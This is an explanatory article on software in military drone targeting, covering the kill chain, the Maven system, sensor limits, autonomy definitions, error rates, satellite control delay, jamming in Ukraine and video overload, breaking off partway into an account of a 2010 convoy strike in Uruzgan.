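# Algorithmic Pattern Recognition in Drone Targeting

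## How a drone strike is decided and where algorithms enter

Algorithmic pattern recognition in drone targeting is the use of software to pick out objects, movements and people in the data that military drones collect, to help decide what or whom to attack. Crews fly these uncrewed aircraft from the ground, often from another continent over a satellite link. The drones can circle over one place for many hours, and a fleet sends back far more video and intercepted signals than people can examine. Armed forces therefore use algorithms to narrow the search. The software can mark a truck in a video frame, follow it through a town, flag its route as suspicious, or put it on a list of proposed targets. In most known cases a person still gives the order to attack. The central dispute is how much that person adds to the software's analysis.

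### From the Predator to Maven

The United States first flew the Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone with cameras but no weapons, over Bosnia in 1995. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) traces the demand for an armed version to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off. By the time American radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away. An aircraft that could both watch and shoot removed that delay. The armed Predator arrived shortly after the attacks of September 2001, and in November 2002 the CIA used one to kill al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen, Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi.

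More drones meant more footage, and by 2010 the Air Force worried that it had too much to watch. In 2017 the Pentagon began Maven, a programme to apply machine learning to drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven started as a narrow experiment to help analysts who were searching footage frame by frame.

Large-scale use began with the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Stanley's figure covers the whole campaign, so it does not show how many of the targets a drone had watched or an algorithm had found first.

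### The aircraft and what it can sense

The MQ-9 Reaper is the Predator's larger successor. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, an enlisted sensor operator works the cameras and weapons, and a mission coordinator joins them when necessary. One crew near the battlefield handles take-off and landing, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission.

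The aircraft's main sensor combines daylight, low-light and infrared cameras with a laser that measures distance and guides missiles. The cameras produce full-motion video, which is continuous video of one small area at a time. An analyst can see from it that a vehicle is a truck, that four people climbed in, and that one of them carried something long, but cannot tell who they are, and often cannot tell whether the object is a rifle or a pipe. Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work at night and show a body in a field or an engine that has just been running, but they don't show colour or most facial detail. Neither kind of camera can see through roofs or thick cloud. The Intercept, a news site that obtained classified documents on drone strikes, reported that some operators compare the narrow view to looking through a soda straw. Crews call it a "blink" when a drone has to move away and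 no other aircraft can take over the watch.

Radar that detects movement sends out pulses and picks out the echoes whose frequency has shifted because the object reflecting them is moving. It can show the traffic on a whole road network at once, even through cloud and darkness. But each vehicle appears only as a dot, so a bus looks much like a lorry, and a vehicle that stops disappears from the screen.

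Phone interception locates a SIM card, and operators infer a name by assuming that the card's owner is carrying it. The Intercept described a device called Gilgamesh, a simulated cell tower carried by a drone, which forces a phone on the ground to connect and locates it from its signals. If the owner has lent the phone to his brother, the operators will correctly locate the phone but misidentify the person carrying it. The Intercept wrote that most drone strikes were aimed at phones.

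### A truck leaves a compound

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack into six steps, together called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Many targets are on a daily order that planners start preparing about three days ahead. Others turn up too late for that, so staff must go through the same steps in hours or minutes.

In a hypothetical hurried strike, a Reaper circles before dawn over a village that the day's surveillance plan lists as an area of interest. The sensor operator has the infrared camera on a walled compound that intelligence staff connect with a bomb-making group when a truck drives out of the gate. The crew sees it, and so do video analysts at another base, who watch the same feed and type what they notice into a chat window. Software may have drawn a box around the truck before any of them reacted.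 This is a detection, a report that an object of a given class is at a given place in an image. The *find* step yields only a candidate for a closer look.

To *fix* the truck, the crew and the intelligence staff must establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough to shoot at it. They may check whether a phone on their watchlist is moving along the same road, or compare the departure with the compound's pattern of life, the record of who usually comes and goes and when. They may also ask for a second aircraft, which takes it away from another job. Air Force doctrine has three levels of identification: side (friend, foe or neutral), vehicle type, and intent. A white pickup can be recognised in a second, so nearly all the difficulty is in establishing its side and intent, which are easier to infer for a column of tanks. If nobody knows who is inside and the case rests on behaviour alone,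 the attack would be a signature strike.

Somebody then has to keep the truck in view as it passes under trees, stops at a market and pulls out beside another truck of the same colour. Software can join successive detections into a *track*, but it may join them wrongly and start following the other truck. If the crew loses sight of the original truck, they go back to the fix step or to the beginning. Analysts can play the recording backwards to see where the truck came from before it reached the compound.

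The *target* step is mostly desk work, done in an air operations centre that may be far from both the crew and the truck. Staff choose a weapon, estimate what else the blast would reach, and check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how force may be used. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate, advises on those rules and on the law of war. Jones and Kinsella wrote in March 2026 that lawyers who give this advice had been losing influence and, in some cases, their jobs. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike. The commander of the joint force can pass that authority to the air commander, who can pass it to the centre's director or to the head of its combat operations division. Certain sensitive targets need approval from above the joint commander. For killings away from the battlefield, The Intercept's documents suggested a chain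 of approval that ran up to the president. The Air Force notes that the *target* step can be the longest of the six.

To *engage*, the staff confirm once more that the truck is hostile and send the order to the crew. The pilot releases the missile and the sensor operator holds the laser on the truck until it hits. Both see a slightly outdated picture because of the delay on the satellite link. Afterwards the drone stays to film the wreck, and analysts *assess* whether the attack worked or needs repeating. They can see that the truck burned, but they often can't tell from overhead video who was in it.

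An armed drone can shorten this sequence because the same aircraft finds the truck and can fire at it. The find and fix steps may happen almost together, and the Air Force accepts that the target and engage steps may then go ahead without lengthy approval.

Algorithms shorten the process further. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, automatic object recognition speeds up finding and fixing, continuous video analysis helps with tracking, and software that sets priorities helps staff choose a weapon in the target step. Co-ordinating a strike by hand, from an observer's first sighting to opening fire, used to take 15 to 20 minutes or more. The ministry now considers that unacceptable, because a target that has time will move or hide. Under American doctrine, delay is also a risk, but a hurried attack leaves less time to co-ordinate, work out the angle of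 approach or wait for a better-suited munition, which raises the risk to bystanders and friendly troops. Faster software could in principle leave more time for these checks, if commanders use the saved minutes on the current target instead of moving on to the next one.

### Three kinds of software

The phrase "AI drone" can refer to any of three things that have little to do with one another.

Flight software keeps the aircraft in the air and on course. According to the *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022), a Reaper that loses its link can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and wait there until the crew regains control. This is a kind of autonomy, but it plays no part in deciding whether the truck is a target.

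Interpretation software turns sensor data into descriptions. For example, it may identify a truck at one location, with a score of 0.83 for how well it fits that class, and locate the same truck elsewhere a minute later. Programs that score behaviour or phone contacts are also interpretation software, though what they describe is much less tangible than a truck.

Recommendation software uses those descriptions to propose an action. It may rank the truck above eleven other candidates, or match it with an aircraft that has the right missile and enough fuel. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which turns an observed threat into a set of options for a commander, according to Newsmax's account of a Pentagon demonstration.

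Automation in flying a drone is separate from automation in choosing its targets. A crew can fly a drone by hand throughout and still attack a truck that software found, scored and proposed, or people can make every judgement about the ground below while the drone flies itself for hours. Errors in interpretation carry over into recommendations, but not the reverse. A program that ranks targets has no independent information about the truck, so if the detection was wrong, the ranking contains the same mistake but looks tidier.

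### Advice and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes options, while a person makes the formal decision. By contrast, the glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find candidates, point them out, rank selected targets and steer itself to the one the operator picked, as long as the operator makes the selection. In the more familiar terms of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", weapons that a person only supervises and can stop have a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons leave the human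 "out of the loop".

If software highlights a truck and an officer orders an attack on it, the officer has chosen the target with the software's help. If the officer instead launches a munition programmed to hit any truck of that description in the district, the munition is autonomous, because it selects which truck to strike. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise emphasizes that an autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits a general target profile and that its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

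The line is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. It is semi-autonomous only because policy leaves the final decision to its operators. In a second example, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive's glossary rules out "any tank of this model" as a specific target group, but it does not specify whether the drones may now hunt the scattered tanks one by one.

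The directive covers only weapons, which leaves out decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that the directive's definition should extend to this software because the decision to strike is moving there from the munition. The proposal is inconsistent about which software to include. Its formal definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude any program that waits for an officer's approval. The next sentence covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include nearly all of those programs. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023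 text.

### Counting errors

In an invented example, software examines 10,000 vehicles in a district, 100 of which are carrying weapons for an armed group. It gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a set value, called the threshold.

| | Carrying weapons | Not carrying weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

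Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here only 90 of 585, or about 15%. An officer who knows only that a truck was flagged should therefore put the chance that it is innocent at about 85%.

The reason is the base rate, the share of true cases in everything the system examined, which is 1% here. Innocent vehicles are so numerous that a small fraction of them swamps the guilty ones. In general:

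precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were carrying weapons, the same software, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 67%. A developer who tests it on footage with a high share of armed vehicles will therefore overestimate its precision in places where they are rarer.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more armed vehicles. A stricter setting might flag 60 of the 100 armed vehicles and only 99 of the others, which would raise precision to 38% but leave 40 armed vehicles unnoticed instead of 10. No setting is correct in itself, so somebody has to decide how many missed weapons are acceptable to avoid wrongly flagging one family. The table also depends on knowing which of the 10,000 vehicles were armed. In a war, people seldom investigate the vehicles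 the software didn't flag, so recall is especially hard to measure.

Published figures rarely include enough of these numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers software identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in live video. That appears to be recall, and nobody can calculate precision without a count of false alarms. The choice of denominator matters just as much when people do the counting. The Intercept published a table from a five-month American air campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan that gave a success rate of 70%, meaning that 19 intended targets had died in about 27 operations. The strikes killed 155 people in total, so intended targets made up 12% of the deaths. The military had classified the other 136 people as enemies killed in action.

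## Flying by satellite: control delay and onboard navigation

Because of the satellite link, a Reaper's crew in Nevada see events in Afghanistan slightly late, and their commands reach the aircraft slightly late. The control delay is the sum of these two lags. It largely explains why software does so much of the flying, but it explains much less well why software is used to pick out suspicious people.

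### From the camera to the crew and back

When the truck in the earlier example drives out of the compound, the drone's camera records a frame of video, and an onboard computer compresses and encrypts it. An antenna sends the frame up to a satellite, which relays it down to a ground station. Cables carry it to the control station, where another computer turns it back into a picture. When the sensor operator swings the camera to follow the truck, the command takes the same route in reverse.

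A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 km above the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot. The frame has to climb to that height and come down again at the speed of light:

2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km per second ≈ 0.24 seconds

The command takes another 0.24 seconds to get back, so the shortest possible loop is about 0.48 seconds, assuming the satellite is directly overhead. If the drone and the ground station are both near the edge of the satellite's coverage area, the one-way time rises to about 0.28 seconds. No single geostationary satellite can cover both Nevada and Afghanistan, so the signal must travel part of the distance by cable or through a second satellite. Ten thousand kilometres of optical fibre add about 0.05 seconds each way.

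Real links are slower than this. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), David Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, relying on a Dutch report from 2005. The low end is a best case, because it leaves only a hundredth of a second for everything except the trip through space. At the high end, compression, encryption, relays, cables, and queues on a crowded link account for three quarters of the delay. Doubling these figures for the round trip gives a control delay of 0.5 to 2 seconds.

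Older accounts give longer delays. SatNews (2009) gave a delay of two seconds for Reapers and Predators flown by satellite. In *A Division of Labor*, an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine item about the Predator, a squadron commander put the delay at six seconds. Neither account specifies whether the figure is for one direction or the whole loop. Light takes about half a second to make the minimum round trip, so nearly all of the six-second delay must have come from the equipment, unless the commander was also counting something else.

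### How far a car moves

A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres per second. The table shows how far the car and a person walking at 5 km/h each travel during one loop.

| Control delay | Car at 60 km/h | Person walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 s (geostationary minimum) | 8 m | 0.7 m |
| 1 s | 17 m | 1.4 m |
| 2 s (high end of the reported range) | 33 m | 2.8 m |
| 6 s (the longest older account) | 100 m | 8.3 m |

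Eight metres is nearly two car lengths, so an operator who aims at the car's position on the screen can put the laser spot on the road behind the car.

*Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena* (Dougherty, Hill and Moore, 2002) simulated an operator on a satellite link trying to keep a laser on a moving vehicle for 30 seconds. The vehicle moves while the image travels to the operator and again while the command travels back. The average miss grew in proportion to both the delay and the vehicle's speed, from less than a foot when the link was almost instant to hundreds of feet when the delay reached several seconds. Random turns by the vehicle did not affect the average, possibly because they cancelled one another out.

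The model lacked measured delays from real drones. It also assumed that the operator aimed at the displayed vehicle, not ahead of it, and that the weapon could not correct its course at the last moment. A practised operator can aim ahead of a car that is driving steadily, and a tracker on the aircraft can hold the laser on the car without waiting for commands from the ground. For steady traffic, then, the distances in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a typical miss.

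The missile's flight takes much longer than the loop. At an average of 300 metres per second, a missile fired from 8 km away needs about 27 seconds to arrive, and the car drives nearly 450 metres in that time. The guidance has to follow the car throughout, with or without a satellite delay. However, the delay leaves the crew less time to change their minds. If a child runs up to the target, they can steer the missile away by moving the laser, but with a control delay of 2 seconds they cannot respond to anything that happens in the final 2 seconds, and their reaction time makes that period longer.

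So the delay can explain an error of several metres, or a few tens of metres, against a moving target, but not an error against a parked truck. It also doesn't explain an attack on the wrong people, because a picture that is a second old shows the same truck with the same unknown passengers. If the analysts have mistaken a family for a bomb-making group, they would make the same mistake with an instant link.

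### What delay does to flying

Delay interferes more with flying than with watching. A pilot who banks the aircraft and sees no response will tend to bank further, then find that both commands have taken effect. According to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey of how drones fail, a 300-millisecond delay might not matter on an automated mapping flight but can make manual control "erratic and dangerous". Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* reports that US Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Predators and Pioneers, a smaller drone, to find the delay at which an operator loses control. They were especially interested in landings.

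Thirtyacre measured the effect of control delay on 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each pilot flew 12 dogfights against a computer opponent set to expert level, 348 in all. Half the fights began head-on at 450 knots and half side by side at 250 knots. He applied one of six round-trip delays to each fight without telling the pilots which: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds. Pilots scored 1 for sitting directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for ending up directly in front of it.

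A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.406 in the fast fights and by 0.470 in the slow ones. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at 0.75 seconds and above they also lost control of their speed. In the fast fights, the score barely changed between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, probably because a pilot could hold one long turn and make fewer corrections. In preliminary trials at 1.5 seconds and above, many pilots flew into the ground.

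Thirtyacre concluded that a control delay of 0.25 seconds is acceptable for flying by hand and that anything over 1.25 seconds is not. A control loop through a geostationary satellite takes at least 0.48 seconds, nearly twice the 0.25-second figure. The longest reported delay, 2 seconds, is well over the 1.25-second limit.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about drone strikes. It left out sensors, weapons and ground targets, and a Reaper circling a village makes none of these manoeuvres. The simulated aircraft could also turn much harder than its opponent, so the fall in the scores is more informative than the scores themselves. Scores also depended on skill, with one pilot averaging 0.668 at the longest delay.

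In *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025) simulated an F-16 flying through a series of fixed points, with an autopilot instead of a pilot sending commands over an imperfect link. They ran more than a million flights on each of two courses, varying the delay and the share of time the link worked, from 50% to 100%. When the link dropped, the aircraft returned to straight and level flight. The success rate declined as the link got worse, then dropped steeply past a certain point. The course with a very tight turn needed a better link than the easy one.

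With a perfect connection and a one-way delay of 0.063 seconds, the F-16 oddly circled the last point indefinitely, though it reached the point at delays of 0.062 and 0.064 seconds. Pang and colleagues call this "latency blockage" and attribute it to a resonance between the delay and the tight turn, so the exact figures apply only to this aircraft and course.

The longest one-way delay in the study was 0.1 seconds, less than half the minimum for a geostationary link, so none of the thresholds applies directly to a Reaper. The study also used a simplified aircraft model and stationary points. More generally, a control system can fail abruptly when its rapid corrections have to cross a delayed link, and shortening the delay slightly does not always help. An onboard autopilot avoids this problem because its rapid corrections don't have to cross the link.

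### Local crews, lost links and automatic landing

For most of a surveillance flight, the autopilot follows a route that the crew enter as a list of waypoints. At 100 metres per second, roughly a Reaper's cruising speed, a turn that starts 2 seconds late starts 200 metres late. A 2-second delay hardly matters several kilometres up in a clear sky, but it matters a great deal a few metres above a runway in a crosswind.

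The Air Force first dealt with the delay by not using the satellite link for take-off and landing. This is the reason for the two crews described earlier, an arrangement known as remote split operations. The local crew use a direct radio link, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine they handed the drone over about 25 miles from the base. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes the 46th Expeditionary Reconnaissance Squadron doing this job from an undisclosed base in Southwest Asia during the campaign against Islamic State. The squadron's pilots said they were there because of satellite delay. They also found the Predator light, easily pushed by crosswinds, and hard to land smoothly.

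A link can also fail completely, so the aircraft needs instructions for that case before it takes off. The Reaper, for example, has a preprogrammed waiting area. Air traffic controllers need to know where an aircraft will go if it loses its link. In a simulation by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, participants rated lost-link routes as effective when published flight procedures included them. A badly chosen fallback can be dangerous. In an example from the 2025 survey, a small drone loses contact behind a tall building, hovers there until its battery runs out, and crashes.

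Automatic take-off and landing removed the need for a pilot at the airfield. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*, the Reaper's system finished its tests on 6 October 2020, including landings in heavy crosswinds and one with the link lost. Sensors on the aircraft supply the rapid corrections, so a distant crew can supervise despite the link's delay. Munguia's *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery, says the crew still watch every phase and can step in. Their commands are still delayed, so intervention is better suited to calling off a landing than to correcting one in its last second.

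Satellite take-off and landing spread quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reported that students landed two Reapers in North Dakota in July 2023 with 10 maintainers on the ground, compared with about 55 on earlier deployments. Garden (2023) recorded in *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover* that the 46th squadron and a crew in the United States launched and recovered Reapers by satellite in Kuwait the same month. Coty and Reedobrien (2024) described the first such flight by an all-Marine team, in Hawaii in June 2024. Munguia wrote that the Air Force intended to eventually end all manual take-offs and landings.

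Satellites in low orbit shorten the delay itself. At a height of 550 km, the trip up and down takes under 4 milliseconds. The signal still has to travel 12,000 km around the planet, which takes 40 milliseconds at the speed of light, so the minimum round trip between Nevada and Afghanistan would be about 0.09 seconds. In that time the car moves 1.5 metres. However, low satellites cross the sky quickly, so the link needs many of them and has to switch from one to the next. Compressing and encrypting the video takes as long as before, so the equipment could account for most of the remaining delay.

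### When jamming cuts the link

A faster satellite link can still be jammed. Dougherty and colleagues warned in 2002 that an enemy might need to jam a drone's link for only the few seconds in which the crew aimed. The war in Ukraine made jamming an everyday problem. Many of the drones there are small first-person-view craft, which a pilot steers through a video feed over a direct radio link, often straight into the target. Both sides jam those links and satellite navigation.

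IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned drone became obsolete within three months. The team then turned to optical navigation, which lets the aircraft keep flying without radio or satellite signals.

A drone without GPS can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but small errors add up over a long flight. To correct them, software can compare camera images of the ground with stored pictures of known places and update the drone's position when it finds a match. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026) reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, that Russia was using this method on its Geran long-range attack drones. Fakti.bg's *Flash* calls the Russian system Susanin and adds that smaller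 Russian drones were already using similar technology. Beskrestnov considers such a drone immune to jamming. Fakti.bg notes that nobody has published how accurate the system is in cloud, in poor visibility or over terrain that has changed. Shelling, for example, may leave a village looking quite different from its stored picture.

Onboard terminal guidance handles the last part of the attack. The pilot picks a target in the video, and software on the drone follows its appearance from frame to frame and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps steering towards the target. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that used this kind of guidance to hit a Russian tank in November 2025, after a person had selected the tank and the link had failed.

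The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, and not on a controlled trial. It also notes that precision was "not very high" and that soldiers expected a hit within a reasonable radius. The success rate measures only whether drones reached the target the operator chose, even if the operator chose wrongly.

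Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones built that year. In September 2026, McAuliffe still thought semi-autonomous systems were a small share of all drones in the war, though she found no reliable count.

Terminal guidance also changes when the human decision takes place. The institute gives an average lock-on distance of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1 km in 36 seconds. If the link fails just after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack during those 36 seconds, even if a bus pulls up next to the target. This gap in control is far longer than the 2-second delay at the slow end of the satellite range.

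The software mostly performs narrow jobs. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) counts terminal guidance and navigation without GPS among the specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200 km flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

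According to McAuliffe, Russia's V2U drone can choose and attack targets after launch, and versions from late 2025 lacked the communications hardware an operator would need to control them. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia after software chose the point to hit within a general area that people had picked.

### What delay and jamming leave unexplained

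The Reaper's history partly supports the idea that delay led to automated flight. Delay kept distant pilots from landing the aircraft by hand, but for years the Air Force used local crews to land it, without any new software. In Munguia's account, automatic landing became attractive later, because the service wanted to spread its aircraft over more airfields and send fewer people to dangerous ones. In Ukraine, automation followed more directly from the loss of control. Jamming cut off the pilot's control, and engineers put guidance on the drone to replace it.

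Drones also process images on board because bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, is limited. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reports that one Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, needed on average five times the bandwidth that the entire US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. The link also has to carry flight data and nose-camera video for the pilot. Griswold's *Spectrum Management* described American drone operations in the late 2000s as short of bandwidth and radio frequencies.

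Nearly all of this load is video sent down from the drone. In Pang and colleagues' simulation, a full set of control inputs is 56 bytes. A modest video stream of 3 megabits per second carries about 6,700 times that much data every second. If a computer on the drone detected the truck, it could send the type, location and time in a message about as short as a command, plus one still image for the crew to check. A jammed link has no bandwidth at all, so Ukrainian firms have trained small models that run on cheap chips inside the drone.

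Control delay and jamming don't explain why designers would build software that judges behaviour. A program that compares a truck's journeys over a week can run on the ground, on stored data, so a one-second delay in each frame doesn't matter. Jamming, if anything, gives designers a reason to avoid such software, because a drone that has lost its link can't look up last week's journeys or a passenger's phone calls and has to work with what its camera can see. Even the V2U, which chooses its own targets, relies on computer vision to recognise objects. That is a serious step towards autonomous weapons, but recognising objects is a different task from inferring that a driver belongs to an armed group because of where he stops.

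Instant, unlimited and unjammable communications would not remove the demand for such software either. The crew over the village would still not know who was in the truck, and every crew could send more video, at higher resolution, to analysts who already had more than they could watch.

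## More video than people can watch

In 2011 the U.S. Air Force was processing more than 1,500 hours of Predator and Reaper video a day, according to Government Executive's *A New AI Learns Through Observation Alone*. That is about what 62 cameras would record running nonstop. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) put the figure at 1,000 hours that January. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reported that by December more than 50 drones were in the air around the clock, enough to record 1,200 hours a day with one camera each.

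The total had grown quickly. In *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (2016), Baghal, an Air Force major, put the drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 at 24 years' worth, or about 580 hours a day. He also cited a forecast that this would increase thirtyfold by 2011, to some 17,000 hours a day, which would have been more than ten times the reported figure. The forecasters may have been counting on new cameras that cover a whole city and produce dozens of video streams each.

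Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* reported in 2017 that about 60% of this footage showed nothing of interest, because the drone was still flying to or from the place it was meant to watch. Clouds made more of it useless. A program could discard the transit footage using only the aircraft's position, without recognising anything in the picture. Teams of three analysts had to find and label the rest, typing what they saw into spreadsheets. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, said analysts spent 80% of their time on such mundane tasks. That figure sounds like an estimate, and he was waiting for Congress to approve $70 million for the software that would relieve them.

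More recent figures are incomplete. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, but precise data are not public. For scale, it cites the satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In Ukraine, a system called OCHI collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder said in December 2024 that it had stored about 2 million hours since 2022, which would take one analyst a thousand years to watch at 2,000 hours a year.

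Intercepted signals pile up even faster than video. *Digital capture and physical kill* (Gregory, 2015) cites a Washington Post report that one database at the US National Security Agency was taking in almost 5 billion records a day in 2012.

### One camera over a whole city

An ordinary drone camera has to be pointing at a car to record it. Wide-area motion imagery photographs a whole town again and again. Software joins the pictures from many small cameras into one very large image. If a bomb goes off in a market, analysts can run the recording backwards to see which house the car carrying the bomb came from, even though nobody was interested in that car at the time.

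The Air Force began using one such system, Gorgon Stare, on Reapers in Afghanistan in 2011. The first version covered a square about 4 km on a side and took about two frames a second. A car at 60 km/h moves more than 8 metres between frames, which makes it easy to confuse with the car behind. According to Baghal, the second version covered four times the area at twice the resolution. If that means twice as many pixels along each metre of ground, each image had 16 times as many pixels.

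The second version used technology from ARGUS-IS, a camera that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built from 368 mobile-phone camera chips. ARGUS-IS has about 1.8 billion pixels, takes at least 12 frames a second and covers roughly 40 square kilometres, so each pixel covers a patch of ground about 15 cm across. A car is about 30 pixels long, but a person seen from above is only three or four pixels wide, which is enough detail to follow someone but far too little to recognise them.

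At 8 bits per pixel, the raw data rate is:

1.8 billion pixels × 8 bits × 12 frames per second ≈ 173 billion bits per second

According to Baghal, the satellites that carried drone video at the time could transmit 12.8 million bits per second, and a new generation due in 2016 would transmit 200 million. One second of raw ARGUS-IS imagery would take 3 hours 45 minutes to send at the lower rate and over 14 minutes at the higher one.

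Compression helps a great deal, but not enough. An official at FLIR, a sensor manufacturer, told an interviewer that operators kept 95% of the image quality when software compressed video from 1.5 billion bits per second to 10 million. The same 150-fold reduction would bring ARGUS-IS down to about 1.15 billion bits per second, still 90 times the older satellite rate and nearly six times the newer one. A laser link could carry that much data, but the atmosphere can disrupt the beam, and Baghal did not expect lasers to solve the drones' bandwidth problem soon.

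The designers of ARGUS-IS put a computer next to the camera. It extracts at least 65 small video windows that people on the ground have requested and sends only those. At 3 million bits per second each, 65 windows just fit into the newer satellite link, while the older one has room for four. The full recording stays on the aircraft, so nobody watches most of the city live.

### How many analysts

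Suppose each video feed needs a team of three at all times. A week has 168 hours, and after leave, training and illness, an analyst might average 34 hours a week at the screen. Each place on the team then takes about five people to fill, so each feed needs about 15.

| What the analysts watch | Screens | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One drone feed | 1 | 15 |
| 65 drone feeds | 65 | 975 |
| One city-wide camera, 65 windows | 65 | 975 |
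| One city-wide camera, whole image in high definition | about 870 | about 13,000 |

Around 2015 the Air Force was flying 65 drone patrols around the clock. A single aircraft with a city-wide camera could occupy as many analysts as all 65 patrols, and they would still see only the sections of the video that somebody had chosen. Nobody would hire 13,000 people to watch one city, most of which is roofs and parked cars, but analysts can't know which 65 sections matter without looking.

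### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio talk suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. About 5 km to the north, vehicles were driving with their lights on. The Afghan soldiers said nobody came down from there at night like that, and the vehicles must be bringing reinforcements.

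According to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), American personnel tracked the vehicles for more than four hours. After a gunship left at 05:34, short of fuel, they relied on one Predator, whose crew was in Nevada. In Florida, a civilian contractor led a team of video analysts, known as screeners, who watched the same feed and typed their observations to the crew. The pilot then radioed reports to an air controller beside the ground commander, an Army captain. The screeners could not speak to the captain or hear what the pilot told the controller.

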